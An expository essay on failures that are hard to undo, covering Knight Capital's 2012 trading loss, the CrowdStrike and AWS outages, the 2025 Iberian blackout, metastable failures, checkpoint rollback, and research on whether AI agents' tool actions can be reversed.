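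When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold but did not have. It eventually lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

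Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected positions from several sources. The monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. Starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

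The technicians then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The previous version still contained Power Peg, and it was no longer harmless because incoming orders still carried the flag. Those seven servers could now make the same error as the eighth. The rollback was a sensible guess, since the trouble had started on the new programme's first day and going back to the previous version is a common remedy for faulty software.

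Lost time, slow diagnosis and mistaken intervention all contributed to the loss. Coupling alone could explain a large loss, because a router that trades this fast can do great damage before anyone reacts. Complexity helps explain why the trading went on for 45 minutes. Knight could have stopped it without understanding the fault by disconnecting the router from the market, but it had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and no automatic limit on the firm's total position. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

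A similar but smaller accident had already happened at Knight. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's controls but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In the SEC's view, the firm had fixed only "the exact problem at hand".

### Why Knight's trades stood

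Knight might still have recovered the money if the exchanges had cancelled its trades. City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the NYSE identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in six. One was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76. According to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange*, the exchange cancelled Wizzard trades made at $4.68 or more.

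The thresholds adopted after the Flash Crash were still in force as a pilot scheme, which the NYSE had just extended to February 2013, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2012). They are based on how far a trade's price is from the market price. Knight mistakenly made too many trades, but mostly at ordinary prices. Only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while the router was running.

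Knight wanted more of its trades cancelled. The SEC held to its rules, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article relayed by the advocacy group Better Markets in *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the rules in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), saying that clear rules on which trades the exchanges could break had given the market certainty.

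An exchange can cancel a trade made at an ordinary price as easily as one made at a penny. In 2010 the exchanges could choose the threshold for cancellation after the event, but by 2012 the rules had fixed it in advance. Whether a trade could be reversed therefore depended on a rule that people had written and could have written differently.

There were good reasons to limit which trades could be cancelled. Cancelling Knight's would have moved its loss to the people on the other side of the trades, who had bought and sold at normal prices and done nothing wrong. Firms that expected such rescues would also have less reason to limit their own routers. Wellington Management, an investment firm, had told the SEC in 2010 that exchanges should cancel trades only in extraordinary circumstances and that it was better to prevent erroneous trades.

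The new thresholds were not Knight's main obstacle, because most of its trades would also have stood under the earlier rules. Those rules came from FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, and set a normal threshold of 10 percent for an event involving five or more securities. FINRA could raise that threshold but not lower it. At 10 percent, trades in more than six of Knight's stocks might have qualified for cancellation.

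Nobody reversed Knight Capital's loss, but the firm survived because outside investors put in new capital. International Business Times' *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch* (2013) quotes the firm as saying that this capital had restored its finances. In July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside an operating system and receives new instructions for spotting attacks several times a day. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released one of these routine updates to Windows computers, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). The file was faulty and crashed the machines that loaded it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers were stuck in a loop of restarting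 and crashing. The outage disrupted airline check-in, hospital records and banks.

According to SecurityWeek, CrowdStrike later identified several causes of the crash. The program that checked new files and the program that read them were written for different inputs. The reading program also had an unnoticed flaw that let it run past the end of its data, and CrowdStrike lacked the test that would have revealed this flaw. Any one of these problems would have been harmless without the others, so the origin of the crash has some of Perrow's interactive complexity.

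The company quickly found the problem and replaced the faulty file with a corrected one. SC Media quotes the company as saying that only machines that had downloaded the update between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC were likely to crash, so the danger to new machines lasted 78 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* states that computers still running normally were no longer at risk from the file.

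The correction could not reach most of the machines that were already down. Falcon received its updates over the internet while Windows was running, and the faulty file crashed Windows as it started. Technicians had to start each machine in safe mode, which loads Windows without most added software, then delete the file and restart. Many disks were encrypted, and each of those machines also required its own recovery key.

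CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online, meaning copies of the company's installed software, was back to more than 97 percent of its level before the update by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release. These figures include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they make the repair of the damaged machines look faster than it was.

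The CrowdStrike outage lasted for days because customers had no other way into a machine when Windows failed to start normally, and most could repair it only by having someone work at its keyboard. CrowdStrike had a corrected file in little more than an hour, so slow diagnosis does not explain the delay, and the repair took no great skill. Tight coupling, in the sense of a missing substitute, is enough to explain how long the outage lasted.

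The CrowdStrike outage was so large because millions of machines loaded the faulty file before anyone could withdraw it. If the company had first sent the update to a small group and waited an hour, technicians would have had far fewer machines to fix in person.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Electricity grids have the same kind of shared dependence. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so a completely dead grid cannot simply be switched back on. Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, the grid operators in Spain and Portugal had substitutes ready when they lost power. They had prepared black-start units, and *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, from the European Union's energy regulator, ACER, also credits hydroelectric plants and the lines from France and Morocco with helping to restore power.

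The collapse took only about 90 seconds. A 49-member expert panel investigated it. Besides the oscillations, disconnections and gaps in voltage control already described, ENTSO-E (2026) lists differences in how operators regulated voltage and uneven means of stabilising the grid. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel called the system's inability to control overvoltage a "key" factor, though not the only one.

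Overvoltage can damage generators, so protective devices disconnect them when it occurs. But a generator may also be helping to hold the voltage down, so disconnecting it can raise the voltage for those that remain. More of them then disconnect, and the cascade can continue without any further outside disturbance. According to Power Peak Digest, sudden disconnections caused the loss of more than 2.5 gigawatts of wind, solar and solar-thermal generation. Like the trading firms' thresholds in 2010, these devices could make the wider failure worse even when they correctly protected the equipment they were responsible for.

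Tight coupling alone explains why nobody stopped the cascade once it was under way, since operators would have been too slow even if the fault had been simple. Their best chance came earlier, when the grid was oscillating but had not yet collapsed, and at that stage complexity also mattered. The trade site Digital Substation reports that the panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout because the grid had too few instruments to record them. The panel had eleven months for this work, so the operators on shift had little hope of doing it in minutes.

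The operators restored the whole system within a day, although the panel's full account of why it had failed did not appear until March 2026. They could restore it without that account because a black start, which restores power after a complete shutdown, follows much the same steps whatever the cause. Restoring the supply could not undo the deaths that occurred during the outage.

Besides the failed black starts, some lines tripped repeatedly while operators were trying to bring them back. The panel recommended mandatory tests every three years and after any significant change to voltage regulators or protection systems. After such a change, equipment may no longer behave as the restart procedure requires, and without a test, operators would find this out only during a blackout.

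## Failures that continue after their cause is removed

CrowdStrike's corrected file did not fix the computers that had already crashed, because the faulty file was still on their disks. A large computer service can also stay down when nothing in it is broken. Every server is running and every program is working as designed, but the service completes hardly any useful work. Engineers call this a metastable failure, meaning one that sustains itself after its trigger has ended.

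Bronson and colleagues described this kind of failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), drawing on cases at Facebook. A distributed system spreads its work over many networked computers. Engineers already had names for particular cases, such as "retry storm" and "death spiral", and the paper brought these cases under one framework. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper in a blog post but thought it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

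The framework has three states:

- Stable. The load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload once the cause has gone.
- Vulnerable. The system handles its normal load, but a temporary overload can tip it into lasting failure.
- Failed. The system stays overloaded and completes very little useful work.

A trigger is the event that starts an overload, such as a surge of users or a network fault. A sustaining effect is a feedback loop that keeps the overload going after the trigger ends.

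### A web application that cannot recover

In one of Bronson and colleagues' examples, a web application sends queries to a database. Suppose the database can complete 300 queries a second, and the application repeats a query once if no answer arrives in time. Retrying is sensible because many failures are momentary. But if the database becomes so slow that every query times out, it receives every query twice. The doubled load stays under 300 as long as fewer than 150 new queries arrive each second, so the database can always catch up. At more than 150, the doubled load exceeds the database's capacity, and it may not recover.

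Suppose the application waits one second for an answer before retrying a query, and a network fault holds up all queries for ten seconds and then delivers them together. At 200 new queries a second, 2,000 queries and 1,800 retries are waiting when the fault ends. The database needs nearly 13 seconds to process them, so new queries also time out and the application retries them, which keeps the database overloaded. The database cannot distinguish the queries that the application has stopped waiting for, so it spends time on answers that nobody will use.

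| New queries per second | Arrivals per second with retries | Waiting when the fault ends | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 280 | 2,660 | Backlog shrinks by 20 a second, and service is normal in about two minutes |
| 160 | 320 | 3,040 | Backlog grows by 20 a second |
| 200 | 400 | 3,800 | Backlog grows by 100 a second |

The length of the fault matters too. At 200 queries a second, a half-second fault would leave only 100 queries waiting. The database would answer them all in time, so there would be no retries.

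After the ten-second fault, the backlog keeps growing if operators wait. They can end the failure by turning away half the users, which cuts the load to 100 new queries a second, or 200 with retries. Turning off retries instead also cuts arrivals to 200 a second. If operators do either five minutes after the fault, the backlog is about 34,000 queries and clears in under six minutes. They can then restore the old load and retry policy, and the system will work as before. The same database under the same load can therefore be healthy or failed, depending only on its recent history.

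### How much load is safe

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, generalise the limit of 150:

safe load = normal capacity ÷ greatest possible amplification

Amplification is the factor by which the sustaining effect raises the ratio of load to capacity. One retry can double the load, so the safe limit is half the capacity. Two retries can triple it, which lowers the limit to a third of the capacity, or 100 queries a second. If the application retries without limit, no load is safe.

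Other sustaining effects reduce capacity instead of adding load. One example is the loss of a cache, a fast store of recent answers. If the cache answers 90 percent of requests, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database and time out. The cache can refill only from successful answers, so it stays empty. The service is safe from this failure only at loads below 300 requests a second.

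To be completely safe, operators would have to give up half the database's capacity in the retry example and nine tenths of the service's capacity in the cache example. Most accept the risk because the vulnerable state is much more efficient. Huang and colleagues call the choice of how vulnerable to be "a best guess", because nobody can fully analyse its consequences in a large system.

### Evidence from incident reports

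Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports to find out how common these failures are. They identified 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable failures.

These figures do not give a rate for failures in general, because companies tend to publish reports only on severe outages. Many of the reports also lack detail, and the survey marks some of its cases as merely plausible. One case does not fit the definition of metastable failure, because the system recovered by itself when the trigger ended. The system was a database cluster running at 10 to 30 percent of its capacity that became overloaded for about ten minutes, and it better illustrates the stable state.

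Huang and colleagues report that the outages lasted from 1.5 to 73.5 hours, although their list includes two shorter ones. More than a third of those with a known duration lasted between 4 and 10 hours. Engineers' errors, including faulty configurations and undetected bugs, account for about 45 percent of the triggers, and load spikes were involved in about 35 percent of incidents. Nearly half the incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained the failure in more than half of the incidents.

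Engineers often began by fixing the trigger, for instance by rolling back a bad configuration. This works if they do it before the failure becomes self-sustaining. After that, they also have to break the feedback loop sustaining it. In over half of the incidents they did so by shedding load, which means refusing or delaying some of the work. However, the survey treated heavy load shedding as one sign of a metastable failure, which may have inflated that share.

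The Twitter case shows how hard it can be to judge how much load to shed. The failure was sustained by garbage collection, in which a program frees memory it no longer needs. A test at peak load on a busy day lengthened the queue of jobs. The waiting jobs used more memory, so garbage collection took longer, which slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue further. Engineers shed load three times. The success rate stopped falling but stayed below the company's target for many minutes, until the service restarted.

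### When recovery causes the overload

Recovery can create more work than a system can handle. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an AWS outage disrupted services that depended on its data centres in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, one copy of the software, running unusually late, overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date. This left DynamoDB without an address in the region, so programs could not open new connections to it. Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

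By then the outage had affected EC2, AWS's service for renting out virtual computers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that the server is under its control. To keep the lease, the software has to check the server every few minutes. The check relies on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual computers that were already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

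When DynamoDB returned, the management software began renewing leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before finishing, and it queued them for another try. This was the same loop as in the web application, except that the excess work came from recovery instead of users. AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse", in which the software could make no progress.

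AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and the software stayed stuck for nearly two hours after the trigger ended. After trying several other measures, engineers broke the loop at 4:14 a.m. by limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines in the management system, which emptied their queues. All servers had leases again by 5:28 a.m.

The delay had also built up a backlog of network settings for new virtual computers. Some of these computers went into service before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed them. The changing results overloaded the checking system and made it remove working capacity from service, until engineers switched off that automatic response at 9:36 a.m. These later problems were not necessarily metastable, since AWS does not report that work on the network backlog had stopped. They help explain why the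 whole event lasted fourteen and a half hours, even though customers could reach DynamoDB again in under three.

AWS has since planned tests of the lease-recovery process and a limit on incoming work that depends on the length of the queue.

### Finding the danger in advance

Testing a real service under every combination of load, queue length and retry policy would take too long. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins with a mathematical model that runs in seconds. The model is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each possible next step from the system's current state, here the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting for a retry. The most worrying settings then go through a simulation that takes minutes, an emulation on real infrastructure that takes hours, and finally a stress test of the service itself.

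In one simulated example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client that gets no answer within five seconds retries up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to 5. If the queue can hold 150 requests, the server stays overloaded for the remaining half hour of the simulation, but if it can hold only 35, the server recovers.

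The queues differ because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so its answers come too late to prevent retries, while a full queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds. With the shorter queue, the server rejects more requests during the surge but can usually answer those it accepts in time. The example also shows that Huang and colleagues' limit is conservative. Five retries can multiply the load by six, so their formula guarantees safety only below about 1.7 requests a second, but the server with the shorter queue recovers at 5.

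In the model, the tipping point for the longer queue is about 40 requests queued and at least 30 waiting to be retried. Isaacs and colleagues call a system metastable if it takes far longer to move between certain groups of states than to settle into one of them. By this definition, a failed system could eventually escape by chance, but not within a useful time. The predictions need checking, because the share of retries was 20 percent higher in the emulation than in the simulation, and the researchers were still looking for the reason.

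*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general definition that doesn't refer to overload. It compares two copies of a system, one fresh and one that has been through a trigger. The second copy is in a metastable state if some endless sequence of inputs, given to both copies, would make their outputs keep differing forever. The state is strongly metastable if no finite run of further inputs can remove this difference, and weakly metastable otherwise. The overloaded web application is weakly metastable because its backlog would clear if users stopped sending queries for long enough.

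Their model of a retry storm contains a strongly metastable state. The server completes three requests in each round, and every waiting request beyond the fourth produces a retry, up to three a round. After a burst of ten requests, the queue settles at seven. It never empties, even if users send no more requests, because three new retries replace the three requests completed in each round.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a metastable state requires a feedback loop. But a loop alone is not enough. An ordinary queue has one, because its current length depends on its length a moment earlier, and it still drains.

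A later paper, *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), makes precise the idea that every part is working. It gives each part a number for its distance from a good state. For a server, this is the amount of queued work beyond what it can complete in one step. For the program that sends retries, it is the number of unanswered requests above a normal level. A part's own actions never increase its number, and the number returns to zero on its own once the part's surroundings behave well. But the two parts can keep each other from recovering. Retries lengthen the server's queue, and while the server answers old copies of requests, newer requests go unanswered.

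The 2026 paper calls such a loop a metastable fault, and proves under the model's assumptions that every metastable failure requires one. Whether a fault leads to failure depends on the order in which the system does its work. In one example, a server that can handle 35 requests per step receives 30 new ones per step, and clients retry every four steps. After a large enough surge, the backlog grows without limit. The server can avoid this without extra capacity or a cut in load by answering new requests before retries.

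On this basis, Farahbakhsh and colleagues criticise load shedding for leaving the underlying problem in place. The criticism applies more to designing a system than to rescuing one, and the paper notes that only drastic measures, such as restarting the system, have ended live failures. Better scheduling could still save operators from having to choose between safety and efficiency, if they can find the loop in time. The paper also describes a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, unlike the usual overload.

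### What would make such a failure permanent

Metastable failures do not resolve on their own in any useful time, but people can usually end them by intervening. Engineers did so in nearly all of the public cases that Huang and colleagues collected, although companies usually write such reports only after a service has recovered. Even a strongly metastable state need not be permanent, because the definition covers only the effects of further inputs, and an operator can also restart the server or change its retry policy. A restart works well for a web service because users can usually resend requests lost from the queue.

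The failure would be permanent only if the loop continued and nobody could break it before the loss occurred. This could happen if the controls for shedding load ran through the overloaded system, or if the parts belonged to many owners and no one had the authority to stop them all. In other systems a restart might be possible but unacceptable, because even a short interruption would cause the loss that operators were trying to prevent.

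In Martin's lake model, the failure can become nearly permanent because phosphorus from the sediment sustains it. Managers in the model can only reduce the inflow of phosphorus, so they have no remedy once the sediment alone can keep the water murky. A real lake could still recover if managers found another way to interrupt this feedback, such as removing the sediment.

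## Why actions cannot always be undone

A restart may suit a web service, but for a program that keeps accounts or runs long calculations, engineers often prefer to roll back to a checkpoint, an earlier recorded state. If the program works alone, rollback loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. Rollback is much harder if the program has already affected something that does not roll back with it, such as another program, a customer or a colleague's file.

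### The domino effect

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) describes how a rollback spreads between programs through the messages they exchange. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, then fails and returns to a checkpoint from before it sent the message. B has now received a message that, according to A's records, A never sent. No correct run could produce this combination, so B must also return to a checkpoint from before the message arrived. The opposite mismatch, where A's records include a message that B has not received, is harmless because the message may still be on its way.

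B's rollback can cancel messages that B sent to A, which may force A to roll back further. Suppose both programs start at 12:00 and save their states independently, A at 12:20 and 12:40, and B at 12:10, 12:30 and 12:50. A sends B a message at 12:05, B sends one to A at 12:15, and they keep alternating every ten minutes until A fails at 12:55.

| Program rolling back | Returns to | Message this cancels | Checkpoint that already includes the message |
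|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:40 | A to B, 12:45 | B's from 12:50 |
| B | 12:30 | B to A, 12:35 | A's from 12:40 |
| A | 12:20 | A to B, 12:25 | B's from 12:30 |
| B | 12:10 | B to A, 12:15 | A's from 12:20 |
| A | 12:00 | A to B, 12:05 | B's from 12:10 |
| B | 12:00 | None | None |

A's failure erases 55 minutes of work by both programs, even though they saved their states five times after starting. This is called the domino effect. With three or more programs, it can also undo the work of a program that never exchanged a message with the one that failed. Messages therefore couple programs more tightly, because engineers can no longer undo one program's work without undoing the work of others.

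Programs can avoid the domino effect by coordinating their checkpoints. If A and B had both saved at 12:30, they would have lost 25 minutes of work. Programs can also log every message and any other unpredictable event, then replay them in their original order. A could then return to 12:40 and repeat its work exactly, including the message it sent at 12:45, and B would not have to roll back. This works only if the log captures everything that could make A behave differently the second time.

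### Effects outside the system

Neither method can undo a system's effects on the outside world. For example, Elnozahy and colleagues note that a printer cannot unprint a character and a cash machine cannot recover money it has paid out.

Suppose a bank's computer approves a withdrawal of $200, the machine pays it out, and the computer then fails and returns to a checkpoint from a minute earlier. The account again shows the $200 that the customer has taken away. Engineers call this the output commit problem. The usual solution is to release an output only once the system can recover the state from which it was sent, whatever fails later. The bank would therefore record the withdrawal on storage that survives a crash before paying out the money. This delays each output. The system also saves each input before acting on it, because a customer may not type the same request again.

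Output commit keeps the bank's records consistent with what happened outside the system, but it does not make the payment reversible, even if the payment was a mistake. If the machine pays $200 to a thief with a stolen card, the bank will have an accurate record of the withdrawal, but output commit does not recover the money.

One alternative is compensation. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, trace an influential form of it to a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. Databases often group operations into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. A long-running transaction can cause cascading rollbacks or severely slow the system. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, each with a compensating operation.

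Suppose someone is booking a trip. The flight and hotel bookings succeed, but no hire car is available. The saga then cancels the hotel and the flight, usually starting with the most recent booking because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

The customer again has no bookings, but the airline may keep a fee, and the hotel may have turned away another guest while the room was reserved. A compensating operation can also fail, for instance if the cancellation deadline has passed.

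### When the checkpoint already contains the fault

Rolling back a system does not help if the restored state contains the same fault. In 2012, for example, Knight Capital's technicians returned their servers to a version that still contained the faulty function.

*Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery* (Lowell, Chandra and Chen, 2000) studied how often this problem prevents automatic recovery. The goal was an operating system that hides crashes from users without help from the software's programmers. This requires two rules.

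The first, Save-work, requires a program to save the result of any unpredictable event before showing the user something that depends on it. Imagine a program that flips a coin, prints "heads" and crashes. If it has not saved the result, it may flip the coin again after recovering and print "tails". The user has then seen both, which could not happen in a correct run.

The second rule, Lose-work, forbids a program from saving its state once it is on course to crash. Suppose unlucky timing leads a program to overwrite a pointer, which records where some data is in memory. The program runs normally until it needs the pointer, then crashes. If it saved its state after the damage, every recovery will restore the damaged pointer and lead to the same crash. Saving just before the damage also leads to the same crash if nothing between the save and the damage can turn out differently.

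Lowell and colleagues call such a stretch of a program's run a dangerous path. It usually starts at the last random event that could have prevented the crash. Random events include signal timing and the order in which messages arrive. User input doesn't count, because the user will probably type the same thing again.

The two rules conflict in this sequence:

1. A chance event sends the program down a faulty path.
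2. The fault damages the program's data.
3. The program shows the user a result.
4. The program crashes.

Save-work requires a save between steps 1 and 3, but Lose-work forbids any save between steps 1 and 4, so no schedule of saves can satisfy both.

To measure how often this happens, Lowell and colleagues inserted seven kinds of programming error into a text editor, nvi, and a database, Postgres, and collected about 50 crashes for each kind. The programs followed the saving schedule least likely to break Lose-work, but in 37 percent of the editor's crashes and 33 percent of the database's, the program had saved its state after the error took effect. A further test confirmed that these were the runs that could not recover. The figures varied with the kind of error. They were 83 and 92 percent when the error changed a random bit in one area of memory, but 4 and 6 percent when the program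 failed to set a variable's starting value.

The paper's best-known figure, that the two rules conflict in more than 90 percent of application faults, is an estimate. Earlier studies of three other software packages found that 85 to 95 percent of recorded bugs did not depend on chance. A program with such a bug is on a dangerous path from the moment it starts, so no checkpoint is early enough. If the same were true of the editor and the database, at most 15 percent of crashes would depend on chance, and automatic recovery could work in at most 65 percent of those, or about 10 percent of all crashes. Lowell and colleagues call this extrapolation "somewhat questionable".

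Automatic recovery did much better with faults in the operating system. Out of 350 crashes for each program, the editor failed to recover from 15 percent and the database from 3 percent. Many of these faults stopped the machine before they could corrupt the program's data.

These failures are not necessarily permanent, since a programmer can still find and fix the bug. To improve the odds of recovery, Lowell and colleagues also suggest that programs save less often and check their data for damage, especially just before saving. A program that crashes soon after an error has had less time to save the damage. But in 7 to 9 percent of the test runs, the program produced incorrect output without crashing, so nothing would have triggered a rollback.

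### Which software actions are reversible

Recent research applies these ideas to AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. The model acts by calling software tools, such as a command that edits a file or sends a message. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring exactly what an agent has changed:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
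- The agent already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet after the event. An agent can delete a public message, but people who have read it still know what it said.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes. The tools were on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

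| Class | Meaning | Example | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading from a database | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Recording a change in Git, a version-control program | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete | 3.4% |
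| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Sending content to an outsider | 21.5% |

The share in R4 looks modest because most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57 percent) are in R4.

These percentages describe labels that Waghmare and Sufi drafted with AI assistance. The percentages do not measure how often agents do something irreversible, since an agent may use one tool constantly and another never. Waghmare and Sufi also labeled the tools cautiously, choosing each tool's basic class by its broadest effect even if most uses are milder.

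The makers of a tool can mark it as read-only or destructive, but these marks do not establish whether its actions can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks for 481 tools into their own classes, and the results differed from the labels they had given the tools in 118 cases. The marks also cannot show that an action is compensable. Nobody has independently verified the marks or the labels.

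Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings, or 50.7 percent, matched the registry's labels. Sufi chose a less reversible class for 67 of the other 73 tools. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1 in the registry, but Sufi rated only two tools R1.

Waghmare and Sufi warn against reading 50.7 percent as a measure of accuracy. The reviewer was one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the tools, an AI system proposed the rating and Sufi approved it as part of a batch. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. This suggests that a tool's name and description often don't provide enough information to decide whether its effects are reversible.

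When Waghmare and Sufi tested closing a browser tab, whether the action could be undone depended on the browser and the page. They typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three.

### Undoing a mistake can erase later work

Restoring even a perfect copy of the earlier state can cause trouble. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and test software then tried to reverse the edit. In some trials, another writer changed the file before the reversal. The researchers compared three methods: restoring the whole file from a snapshot, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and comparing the versions to try to remove only the agent's edit.

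| Change after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Remove only the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| Another writer changes a different paragraph | Later work lost | No action | Agent's edit removed and later work kept |
| Another writer changes the same line | Later work lost | No action | No action |

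Each result was the same in all four versions of the file, which differed only in their characters and line endings. Restoring the whole file brought back the original exactly, so a test that only compared the two would have passed. A useful test must also check whether later, legitimate work survived.

The same thing happened with other tools. In Git, an agent recorded a change, and then a contributor recorded another. A command to go back one step removed the contributor's change from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on the disk. In a database, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but also destroyed the new row.

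As in the domino effect, rollback discards everything that happened after the checkpoint, including correct work. The two safer methods avoided this, but sometimes only by leaving the mistake for a person to fix.

Waghmare and Sufi list many limits to their experiments. They used small, artificial files and databases on a local machine and picked cases to test particular claims, so the results do not show how often recovery fails in practice. Writers took turns, so the experiments did not cover the harder case of two people changing a file at the same time. The test software, rather than the classification system, provided the backups and merges, and no experiment measured whether the classes reduce harm in real use. But a few counterexamples are enough to support the paper's narrower conclusion that having an undo command does not make an action safe to automate.

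### Rewinding an agent

Several systems from 2026 try to help agents recover from their mistakes. The most direct is *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), built for long software tasks. Each time the model makes a decision, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context (the text the model works from). An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, write a note about what went wrong and resume from there with the note.

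Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 percent of the tasks without rewinding and 87.8 percent with it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the rise was smaller, from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. MettleBench may suit rewinding particularly well, because its tasks have many linked requirements and a step towards meeting one can undo another.

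In one task, an agent had to repair software that reads astronomical images and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. A wrong setting overwrote these files with valid images. An agent without AgentRewind created new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals, and the task failed. With AgentRewind, an agent that made the same mistake went back to just before it, recovered the original files and kept the repairs it had already completed.

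Rewinding the context without the files gave a success rate of only 43.9 percent, which was worse than not rewinding at all. A likely reason is that the restored context described the files as they had been earlier, while the files still contained the later changes. This is the mismatch between A and B in the domino example.

AgentRewind can undo changes only in the agent's workspace. Zhuang and colleagues state that network requests and calls to outside services "cannot be undone". In their tests, they also told the agent the first requirement it had failed, which gave it a clear signal that something was wrong. An agent in real use may not get such a signal until long after the mistake.

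### Choosing a safe checkpoint

The newest checkpoint may not be a good place to resume. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a document with an approved version, A, and a newer version, B, that has failed a check. If a tool then breaks down, the agent should resume from A. In Lowell and colleagues' terms, restoring B would bring back a state that is already corrupt.

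Zhang and Liu's design, the Recoverability Primitive Runtime (RPR), selects a permitted checkpoint and a permitted next action. If no such pair exists, it stops the agent from continuing automatically. In all 20 trials with documents written by a language model, RPR selected the approved version, while a simple system that always restored the newest checkpoint selected the rejected one.

However, every document in both groups passed its final check, because the model repaired the rejected versions after restoring them. Choosing the wrong checkpoint did no lasting harm in these trials, but a good final result can hide a bad earlier decision. This may matter more when a fault is harder to detect than the ones in this test.

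People must supply RPR's rules for which checkpoints and actions are permitted, so a perfect score shows that RPR followed those rules but doesn't show whether they were right. The same is true of another set of 36 runs, in which RPR correctly continued in 12 and stopped in 24. In half of the runs that required a stop, the checkpoint was still acceptable, but an earlier action might have changed something outside the system, so trying again could have repeated the effect.

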